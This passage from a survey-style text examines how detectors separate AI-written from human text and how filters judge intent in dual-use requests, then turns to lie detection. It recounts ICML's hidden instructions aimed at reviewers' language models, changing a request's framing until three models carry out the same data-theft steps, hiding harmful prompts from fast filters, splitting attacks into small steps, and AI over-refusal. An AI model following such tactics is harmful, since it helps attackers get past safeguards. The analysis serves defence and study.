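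The harder part of the collection contains 26,535 reviews by five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least four prompts for each kind of review. The researchers ran two commercial detectors on it, Pangram and GPTZero, and three open ones that measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The commercial detectors label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human", and the researchers counted only "AI" as a flag, to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

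| Detector | Generated from the paper: flagged | Expanded from key points: flagged | Polished: flagged | Untouched human: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The two detectors that almost never flagged a polished review missed more than half of the generated ones. The commercial detectors caught nearly all generated reviews but also flagged about 3% of the polished ones, even though the rule allows polishing. The researchers checked these flagged polished reviews by hand and found no new technical content. The share of polished reviews flagged depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with Qwen 3, and GPTZero's from 1.3% to 9.2%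 with the same two models.

NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false positive rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations of misconduct. This figure assumes that every reviewer polishes with AI. If a third did, there would still be 750. They conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce rules that allow reviewers to use AI only for polishing.

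Other kinds of polishing gave similar results, with one exception. Pangram labelled 2.4% of reviews "AI" when the polishing prompt also asked for a personal style, such as short sentences and British spelling. Machine translation into another language and back gave rates of about 1% or more. But when the researchers accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled none of them "AI" and 11 "mixed".

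Reviewers can also break the rule by accident. If they attach the paper, set a generous word limit or forget to say that the content must stay the same, the model often adds new points. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". An honest reviewer who runs a polished review through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, may make it more likely to be flagged. GPTZero flagged 65.6% of polished reviews after humanizing, up from 3.0%.

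### Weak detectors

The same numbers show that the polished and generated reviews in this test were very different. Pangram flagged 97.0% of reviews generated from the paper and 3.1% of polished ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is at least about 0.94. Accusing people of misconduct still requires a lower error rate than this.

A better detector could get closer to that. Saha and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on part of their collection and tested it on other reviews by the same models. It caught at least 99.9% of the generated and expanded reviews and flagged 1.4% of the polished ones. But when they left Qwen 3 out of the training data, the detector flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen 3 had polished. When they left out Llama 3.1, it missed between 8% and 14% of that model's generated and expanded reviews. Conferences can't know in advance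 which models their reviewers will use, so they can't count on the lower error rates.

Giving a detector more information doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When Fast-DetectGPT also received parts of the paper under review, the share of AI-generated reviews it caught rose from 72.1% to 75.3%, but its false positive rate on AI-polished reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%.

The 3% rate for short reviews may not apply to whole papers. NeurIPS 2026 rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track based on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram had flagged. A detector's errors on different passages of a paper may be correlated, because one author's style runs through all of them. If the errors were independent, the detector would almost never wrongly flag half of a polished paper. Saha and colleagues note that they can't tell from their short reviews how much the shared style matters.

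### How much editing counts

The reviews expanded from key points are harder to judge because a person supplied the opinions and a model wrote most of the words. Saha and colleagues describe these reviews as mixed but count them as violations, because the model was prompted to do more than polish. Pangram labelled 92.6% of them "AI" and 5.8% "mixed". Pangram's maker had estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% may include many reviews expanded from key points.

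*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports how detector scores change as a model does more of the writing. The researchers took 306 scientific abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 and had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% |
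| Rewritten with the article at hand | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Written anew from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The 64.4% is about 20 times the rate for polished peer reviews, largely because the two studies used "polishing" to mean different things. The researchers prompted the model to improve the abstracts' prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, so the results were rewrites, not grammar corrections. They also counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues used the detectors' own "AI" label.

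The two studies' results for humanizers also differ. Fewer than 4% of the rewritten and new abstracts were still flagged after being run through the humanizer Undetectable AI. But after generated peer reviews were run through the same company's tool, Pangram still labelled 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "mixed". The texts and the versions of Pangram differed, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

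Companies that sell detectors draw the line at different points along this range. Pangram Labs (2026) divides its score for version 3.3 at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and AI. The Decoder reports that the company called such boundaries "more of an art than a science". The free version of Pangram 3.0 showed lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. On the polished peer reviews, Pangram returned "human" for 74.7% and "mixed" for about 22%, while GPTZero returned "human" for 10.5% and "mixed" for about 86%. A conference that banned all AI use would therefore catch about a quarter of these reviews with Pangram and about nine-tenths with GPTZero.

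Counting "mixed" as AI use also produces many more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested Pangram on applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2022, when applicants had almost certainly not used chatbots. Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" for 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants each year. When "mixed" labels counted too, the rate rose to between 6.3% and 11.9%. The corresponding rate per essay was lower, at 1.4% to 2.8%, because each applicant submitted several essays and was counted if any one of them was flagged. Some of these flags may reflect grammar checkers, which already existed, since Pangram also labelled some Grammarly-edited reviews "mixed".

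Two detectors can also disagree about the same text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, of which Pangram had labelled 500 human and 500 AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, with GPTZero labelling 10 of Pangram's human articles "AI" or "mixed" and 108 of its AI articles "human". The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram Labs, attribute the 108 mainly to different treatment of mixed text. But they counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI, so GPTZero had labelled all 108 simply "human". Nobody recorded how the reporters wrote these articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

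*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) offers one possible way to separate low from high AI involvement. Involvement is low if the model changes only word choice and the form of individual sentences, and high if it restructures the text. A conference could write this distinction into its rules, and vendors could then test their products against it.

### Estimating the degree of editing

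Several recent detectors estimate how much a model edited a text, and their results are the best evidence that the final wording reveals something about its history. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, had language models edit human texts and scored each result by how far it had moved from the original. They then trained a model to predict that score from the edited text alone. Thai and colleagues report that it sorted texts into human, AI and mixed with an F1 score of 90.4%. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that are correct.)

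AI editing also leaves different traces from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and AI-generated ones, using 14 simple features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones. Edited texts stayed close to their originals in variety of vocabulary but had a smaller share of content words, such as nouns and verbs.

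A simple classifier using these features separated edited from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98. By Sadasivan and colleagues' bound, this requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.80, so the lowest possible average error is at most 10% and may be far lower. EditLens reached only 0.85 on the same task but did better at separating edited from human text, with 0.97 against the simple classifier's 0.80. However, all the edits came from three open models, and nobody tried to make generated text look edited.

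*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector that looks separately for the creator and the editor of a text. It looks for signs of the creator in how the parts of the argument fit together, and for signs of the editor in the style of short segments. It outperformed 12 other methods. This approach could help enforce rules on AI polishing, because light polishing changes the wording but not the order of the argument.

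Estimating the exact amount of editing is harder. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren et al., 2026) trains a detector to score each word. In the training data, an unchanged word is labeled 0, an inserted word 1, and a replaced word somewhere in between, depending on how much the meaning changed. The average score over all words is the estimate of total editing. On texts that a model was asked to polish to different degrees, this estimate had a correlation of only 0.578 with the requested degree, and EditLens reached 0.470. The correlations may be low partly because models don't always edit as much as requested.

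The rest may be due to missing information, because the correct score depends on a draft that the detector isn't given. Suppose 70% of the texts with a certain wording are lightly edited drafts with a true score of 0.1, and 30% are fully generated, with a score of 1. A detector trained to minimize its squared error will return the average, 0.37, which is wrong for all of these texts. More training data would only bring it closer to 0.37. It is unknown how often real essays and reviews are this ambiguous.

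### Drafts, edit histories and oral examinations

If the writer also submits the original draft, one can measure how much the model changed. Shan and colleagues calculate an edit ratio by dividing the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the final text by the length of the longer version. Twelve changes in a 300-word review give an edit ratio of 4%.

Someone could cheat by asking a chatbot for both a clumsy draft and a polished version of it. A school or conference could therefore run its detector on the draft as well as the final text, because good detectors are much more reliable at telling whether a person wrote a draft than at recognizing polishing.

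*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) calculates the human contribution by dividing the information that the person's input provides about the output by the total information in the output. For example, if a model needs 1,000 bits to specify a text without seeing the person's notes and 300 bits after seeing them, the notes account for 70% of the information. Without the notes, the method can estimate only the minimum human contribution that the text required.

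An edit history adds the order and timing of changes, which can show whether an essay grew over several days or arrived in a single paste, though a student can retype a chatbot's answer by hand. An oral examination, which Schnell recommends for suspected essays, tests whether the student understands the argument. A student who has studied a generated essay carefully might pass, which is acceptable if the assignment was meant to teach the subject but not if it was meant to teach writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends considering drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation together, but it did not test how often such a review would be wrong.

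Organizers can also create evidence of AI use before anyone starts writing. Saha and colleagues describe how ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any language model that read the file to include two phrases from a list of 170,000 in its review. The organizers used the phrases to identify 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. Uploading the paper and copying out the chatbot's answer would probably put the phrases in a review, but giving the chatbot only a draft to polish would not. The method misses reviewers who notice and remove the phrases, and it would also catch a reviewer who attached the paper just to help with the polishing.

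## Benign and malicious intent behind the same request

A programmer who asks a chatbot to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix them. Someone who stole the code, or who wants to attack a company that runs it, can type the same words. The example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), which announced a program that gives verified security workers fuller access to the company's models. OpenAI wrote that it can be difficult to tell whether someone means a particular action for defense or harm, and that restrictions on such ambiguous requests had hindered good-faith work.

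Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct decision about a request as

H = h(T, I, C),

where T is the text, I is the sender's intent, and C is the context, such as the sender's role, the system the sender wants to test and whether its owner has agreed. A classifier that receives only T can still decide well if the text reveals enough about the other two. It often does, because people with different aims tend to ask for different things. When they ask for the same thing in the same words, the text can't help.

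### Ten thousand identical requests

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people send exactly the same request to find vulnerabilities, and 100 of them are malicious. These requests form a collision, so a filter that reads only the text must either turn away all 9,900 legitimate users or serve all 100 malicious ones, unless it chooses at random. Choosing at random would serve the same share of both groups.

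Now suppose the filter also receives a credential, such as proof that the sender works on a security team. In this example, 80% of legitimate users and 5% of malicious users have one.

| Policy | Legitimate requests served | Malicious requests served |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 9,900 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Serve a random 80% | 7,920 | 80 |
| Serve only credential holders | 7,920 | 5 |

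Serving only credential holders helps as many legitimate users as serving a random 80% of requests, but it lets through 5 malicious requests instead of 80. Including credentials in the input raises the total variation distance (TV) between legitimate and malicious users' inputs from 0 to 0.75, the difference between the shares of each group that hold credentials (80% and 5%).

If all errors count equally, however, requiring the credential is worse than ignoring it. Serving everyone gets 100 decisions wrong. Serving only credential holders gets 1,985 wrong, because it refuses 1,980 legitimate users and still serves 5 malicious ones. Even among people without a credential, legitimate users outnumber malicious ones by 1,980 to 95, so serving them too produces the fewest errors.

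Whether to require the credential therefore depends on how much worse it is to serve a malicious request than to refuse a legitimate one. Let c be the harm from serving one malicious request, measured in refused legitimate requests. The total harm is then 100c from serving everyone, 9,900 from refusing everyone, and 5c + 1,980 from serving only credential holders. Serving only credential holders does the least harm when c is between about 21 and 1,584. Below that range it is better to serve everyone, and above it, to refuse everyone. If no credential were available, the best policy would switch from serving everyone to refusing everyone at c = 99.

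These results also depend on few malicious users holding the credential. If stolen or borrowed accounts raise the share of malicious users who hold it from 5% to 40%, the credential policy serves 40 malicious requests and TV falls to 0.40. The policy then has the lowest loss only when c is between 33 and 198.

### Similar requests for different actions

Most malicious requests don't match a benign one word for word. Schwarz tested whether classifiers can separate requests that are similar but not identical, using pairs that language models drafted and Schwarz reviewed by hand. Each pair has a request for a harmful action and a request, in a similar form, for legitimate work on the same topic. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation. The main collection has 70 pairs.

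The classifiers were *activation probes*, which read a language model's internal activations as it processes a request. Schwarz trained each probe on 100 plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 everyday requests from Alpaca. The probe scores a new request by how far its activation lies along the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Schwarz set the threshold so that a probe would catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to new data. The broad test used other AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal by models.

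| Model that the probe reads | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests caught, 70 pairs | Harmless requests blocked, 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The same probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so a company that tested them only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms. On the pairs, the Mistral 7B probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones, so at that threshold it did no better than blocking the same share of requests at random.

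The scores were more informative than the decisions. Within a pair, the harmful request got the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. But scores varied a lot between pairs. If the harmful and harmless requests score 14 and 12 in one pair and 11 and 9 in another, the harmful request scores higher in both, but any threshold low enough to catch the 11 also blocks the harmless 12. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average error was still 23% to 33%.

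Much of the probes' success on the broad test probably came from vocabulary. Schwarz also trained two simple classifiers whose only inputs were words or short strings of characters. They reached an AUROC of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, which is close to guessing. AdvBench requests use different words from ordinary ones, so a classifier can do well on the broad test without learning anything about the action requested. Schwarz trained more flexible probes on the same broad data, and these made the opposite kind of error. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

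Despite these results, a model's activations do contain the distinction. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the pairs themselves and tested them on unseen pairs, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models in this part of the study, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. The lowest of these errors implies a TV of 0.93 or more for this kind of request, allowing for sampling error and some luck in picking the best of nine classifiers. The model computes its activations from the text, so the text must separate the two groups at least as well. Even a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on matched pairs.

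The distinction was therefore already present, and the original probes had learned the wrong thing from their training data. Schwarz states that their failures do not establish a minimum achievable error. A different kind of probe, built from about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, did much better without training on any of the test pairs. It caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three further collections of pairs, it blocked only 5% to 14% of the harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

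The high scores after matched training may be somewhat inflated, because language models wrote the pairs and a classifier can learn a writer's quirks along with the intended distinction. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs kept an AUROC of at least 0.930 on two other collections, but models had also written those, following similar instructions. An AI judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels for single requests but found the requests similar in form in only 72% of its pair comparisons, so the pairs were less closely matched than intended.

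The labels also describe the action requested, and no one tried to establish the sender's real purpose. A burglar who asks for a security review would be labeled harmless in this study. Its results therefore show that text can reveal what someone wants done, but not that it can reveal why they want it.

### Requests that fit either purpose

The purpose of a real request is often unclear. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models handle such requests, using 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Each set has a clearly benign version, a clearly malicious version, and a "dual-use" version that could come from either kind of sender. It also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts across all sets. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students reviewed the result.

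If a classifier must label a dual-use prompt either "benign" or "malicious", neither label is correct. Uppaal and colleagues instead call for a response that helps an honest sender without giving a dishonest one what they need. Everyone who sends the prompt can get the same response, so nobody has to tell the senders apart, but honest users get less than they asked for.

The 20 models tested often failed to find such a response. Uppaal and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers a zero. On dual-use prompts the models averaged 0.48, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.63. The researchers also compared the answers to five wordings of each dual-use prompt. On average, a model answered all five safely for 53% of the prompts and all five unsafely for 21%. For the remaining 25%, safety depended on the wording, although the five wordings meant the same thing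 and were equally ambiguous about the sender's purpose.

Giving only general information about the risky topic did not make models' answers safer. These answers were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. General answers can still describe weak points and how to exploit them. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one in detail, with only 19% of those answers unsafe. For example, a model asked how burglars defeat a lock could give advice on choosing a better lock.

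Some of the unsafe answers came from models that could recognize the risk. The researchers took the dual-use prompts each model had answered unsafely, showed them to it again without its answers, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, though they had given neither. A better classifier would not fix the second kind of failure, because the model had already classified the prompt correctly.

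The exact rates are less certain than the pattern because the prompts are synthetic and an AI system graded the answers. On dual-use prompts, the AI system's harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human rater typically differed from the others by 0.56.

### Training a classifier to state the intent

If a request's purpose matters, it seems sensible to have a classifier infer it before judging the request. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Paved with True Intents*. They chose 1,275 English prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier, which had given each a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. For each prompt, annotators wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and judged whether the prompt was harmful.

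Ferrao and colleagues used these annotations to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. Both versions had to write down the user's intent and then give a label. One earned a reward for a correct label in the right format, while the other earned its full reward only if its stated intent also matched the human annotation. They compared the two versions' F1 scores on five outside benchmarks.

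| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 0.749 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing safety classifier in the test | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward for the label | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward for the label and the intent | 0.836 |

Rewarding an accurate statement of intent raised average F1 across the five benchmarks by 0.018, a modest gain but more than chance would easily explain. It helped most on XSTest, where F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958, and on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, where it rose from 0.685 to 0.743. It slightly lowered F1 on two of the benchmarks.

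The data processing inequality implies that the training can only help the classifier use information already in the prompt. In a few cases, an earlier version of the classifier had correctly described a user's harmless goal but still called the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. The new training corrected such errors.

The annotators had only the prompt, so the intent they recorded is what a reader would infer from it. Nobody asked the senders what they intended. The annotators also often disagreed about harm. On prompts that more than one person labelled, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators call half of the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two of them agree on about 78% of prompts. Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness, but the researchers had selected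 these prompts for being hard to judge.

Ferrao and colleagues compared the earlier classifier with three more advanced training methods, and about 30% of its errors persisted under all three. Many of these errors involved dual-use requests or harmful requests with an innocent cover story. A better classifier might still catch some of the cover stories.

### Instructions that a fast filter cannot find

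A malicious prompt can also differ from a benign one in a way that a filter has no time to discover. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem about this case. It rests on three assumptions:

- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that a sender can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation.
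- The filter runs much faster than the language model it protects.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough that there are a great many of them.

Under these assumptions, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that makes them computationally indistinguishable from innocent ones to any filter of this kind. The harmful prompts still produce harmful output, and a filter with as much time as the model could find out what they contain.

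The theorem establishes that at least one such model exists. Ball and colleagues had to design it for the purpose and grant that its behavior may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly turned into real attacks. The result rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model. It doesn't give an error rate for a filter in front of an ordinary chatbot or imply that ordinary malicious requests look like benign ones. Most people who misuse a chatbot write plain sentences without hidden puzzles.

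It also has little bearing on "find vulnerabilities in my code". Even with unlimited time, a filter would find nothing hidden in that request, because the text doesn't indicate the sender's purpose.

### Judging the content of a request

One way to handle requests with unknown purposes is to ignore purpose when deciding whether to refuse. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose this for computer security requests in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They argue that a request does not reliably reveal its sender's intent, especially when the sender has reason to hide it, and that companies should judge the request's technical substance instead.

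The framework rates each request on five scales. The first two measure how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much harm that attack could do. The third measures the expertise the answer would supply. The last two concern defense and measure how much the answer could improve someone's security and how often legitimate users make such requests. The first scale separates requests that might all begin with the same piece of code.

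| Request | How much of an attack the answer carries out |
|---|---|
| Check this code for syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none |
| Scan it for common security vulnerabilities | Minimal |
| Scan it and write an exploit for each vulnerability | Meaningful |
| Write the exploits, find targets online and attack them | All or nearly all |

A company then turns the ratings into a policy that suits its tolerance for risk. Linder and colleagues sketch a very strict policy in which the model answers only if the possible harm is low and the benefit for defense is at least moderate. Looser policies use all five scales.

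Two identical requests always get the same ratings, and therefore the same correct decision, so the framework has no collisions. This is because the label now describes the risk of the request instead of the user's intent. The company now promises to separate risky requests from less risky ones, which a classifier that reads only the text can in principle do. But 100 of the 10,000 people in the earlier example are still malicious, and the policy's decision will be wrong for either them or the legitimate users.

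Judging a request by its content rather than its introduction can make a model more consistent. Linder and colleagues wrote a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and delete the access logs. Three leading models refused it with one introduction and carried it out with another, although the actions were identical. Introductions are easy to write, so an attacker who is refused can try a more innocent one. Ignoring introductions discards some evidence, since a few people announce that they mean harm. A company could refuse those people and still ignore claims of good intentions.

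The scale for legitimate use estimates how often legitimate users send a request, which is P₀(x) in the earlier formulas for the Bayes error. Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version might also estimate how often malicious users send it, or P₁(x), because the ratio of the two could matter more than either alone. With both numbers, the framework would again estimate intent, this time as a probability for everyone who sends the request.

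The approach has practical drawbacks. Experts rated the example requests by hand, and Linder and colleagues leave open how to automate the ratings. The experts also disagreed, with some estimating that extracting data from a Windows password database takes one to three years of experience and others three to ten. Linder and colleagues call the ratings of legitimate use highly subjective, because each expert knows the habits of only a few workplaces.

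A more serious weakness is that the framework assesses each request separately, so an attacker can evade it by dividing an attack into small steps that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example. They say companies need additional controls that assess many requests together.

Legitimate users can also bear a heavy burden. Professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and their requests get high risk ratings because they use the same techniques as attackers. A policy based only on content must either refuse the testers or serve the attackers who imitate them. Linder and colleagues suggest tiered access, which gives more freedom to users who have proved their identity.

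### Adding identity and history

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works on that principle. It began in February 2026 as a trial with GPT-5.3-Codex and had three levels by May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with two prompts. The first is a request for a working exploit for a published vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit. The second prompt is a request to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused this even with Trusted Access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of approved users, wrote a program for attacking live targets and, in OpenAI's example, used it to break into a local test service.

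Each prompt had the same text at every level, but OpenAI had different information about the account. The credential played the same role for the 10,000 identical requests. OpenAI also keeps some limits on content for approved users. In May it said it would continue to block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

The calculation for the credential suggests why a company might combine the two kinds of rule. The content of a request largely determines c, the harm from serving it to a malicious user. A request to explain a common vulnerability might have a c below 21, in which case the company should serve everyone. A request to write an exploit might fall in the range where the company should serve only credential holders. For a request to spread malware, c may be so high that no credential is good enough. The actual boundaries would differ for each kind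 of request because the share of malicious senders differs.

Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, because a credential is only a safeguard while the right person is using it. Organizations can instead confirm that their own login systems protect against phishing. These measures make it harder to steal an account, but they can't stop an approved employee from attacking a former employer. A verified tester may also have permission to test one website but not another. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorization. A filter could receive each of these facts as input if someone can verify it.

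A user's request history can provide further evidence of intent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after asking for vulnerabilities, 0.2% of the 9,900 legitimate users and 30% of the 100 malicious ones go on to ask for a list of other companies that run the same software. About 20 legitimate and 30 malicious users would then have made both requests, so 60% of the users who made both would be malicious, compared with 1% of all those who made the first. An attacker can avoid showing this pattern by spreading the requests over several accounts, which is harder when each account needs a verified identity.

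In August 2026 OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports the share of requests that each model completed in an OpenAI test.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
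| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

TechRadar describes these as typical requests from defenders, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* calls them "advanced cybersecurity requests". The second description is more plausible, because OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders and would be unlikely to do so if it refused 98% of their ordinary work. Basic approval therefore made almost no difference for advanced requests, and defenders needed access to the specialized model. The figures measure how often the models help, but not how many malicious people get through the approval process, which matters just as much and corresponds to the 5% in the credential example.

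Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported in November that OpenAI would also restrict access to its next model, GPT-6 Cyber, at first offering it only to a small number of approved customers because of the risk of misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training guards against the model going further than its user intended, but a dishonest user can still set a scope that allows misuse.

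The harm from identity checks falls mainly on legitimate people without the right documents, 1,980 of whom go unserved in the example. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that large companies have the resources to qualify for restricted access, but the independent volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software those companies rely on often don't. OpenAI does accept individuals, and it gives selected maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to a security tool. Volunteers who aren't selected may still have to deal with the vulnerabilities that other people's AI systems find.

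Approved users also receive models with weaker safeguards, so someone approved by mistake can do more damage than someone with an ordinary account. OpenAI acknowledged in August that such models carry additional risks from misuse and misalignment. It has also begun letting approved security companies build the models into products for their own clients, which puts another organization between OpenAI and the person typing the request.

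Both kinds of rule lose much of their value once a refused user can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes the present as a limited period in which defenders can strengthen their systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

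## Honest and deceptive statements by people and AI models

Two employees each tell their manager, "The customer's files are gone," but the files are still on the server. One employee ran the wrong command and believes the files are gone. The other never tried to delete them and is lying. A classifier that reads only the sentence gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the lie from the honest mistake.

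Checking the server would show that both statements are false, but not who lied. Researchers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so even a true statement can be a lie. If a colleague had deleted the files that morning without the second employee knowing, that employee's statement would have been true but still a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about strategic deception, which also requires the speaker to be trying to create a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something.

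A lie detector needs an input that depends on what the speaker believes or wants. For people, this could be their words, tone of voice, face or a bodily signal such as heart rate. For an AI model, researchers can also read the numbers the model computes internally.

### Judging people by their words and behavior

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 short statements by 16 strangers. The paper excluded studies in which the judges had training, knew the speaker or used an aid such as a polygraph.

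The judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They called 48% of the lies deceptive, but also 39% of the true statements. These rates differ by about nine percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) between the lies and the truths in these studies was at least about 0.09. Average accuracy in individual groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but many of the groups were small. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points.

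Judges who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for both together. In studies that compared the media directly, judges did better with a transcript than with a silent video, and about as well with a transcript as with sound. The little useful information they had therefore seems to have been mostly in the words. Judges were right 55.9% of the time if they had previously seen or heard the same speaker, and 52.3% if they had not.

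Visible nervousness misled the judges. When they watched silent videos, they believed 54% of the speakers who had no particular reason to want to be believed, but only 47% of those who had one. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear being disbelieved resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying.

People's poor judgment of lies does not prove that the statements lack signs of lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) describes two possible explanations, that people may rely on the wrong cues or that there may be few valid cues. A large review of 158 possible signs of lying supports the second explanation, because most of the signs had no relation to lying and the rest were generally weak. A classifier could still get a useful signal by combining many weak cues.

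These results apply to brief encounters with strangers. A detective who can compare a statement with phone records has information that the judges in these studies lacked. Most of the studies also used equal numbers of lies and truths, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Judges tend to believe what they hear, so they would be right more often where most statements are true, without being any better at recognizing lies.

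### The polygraph

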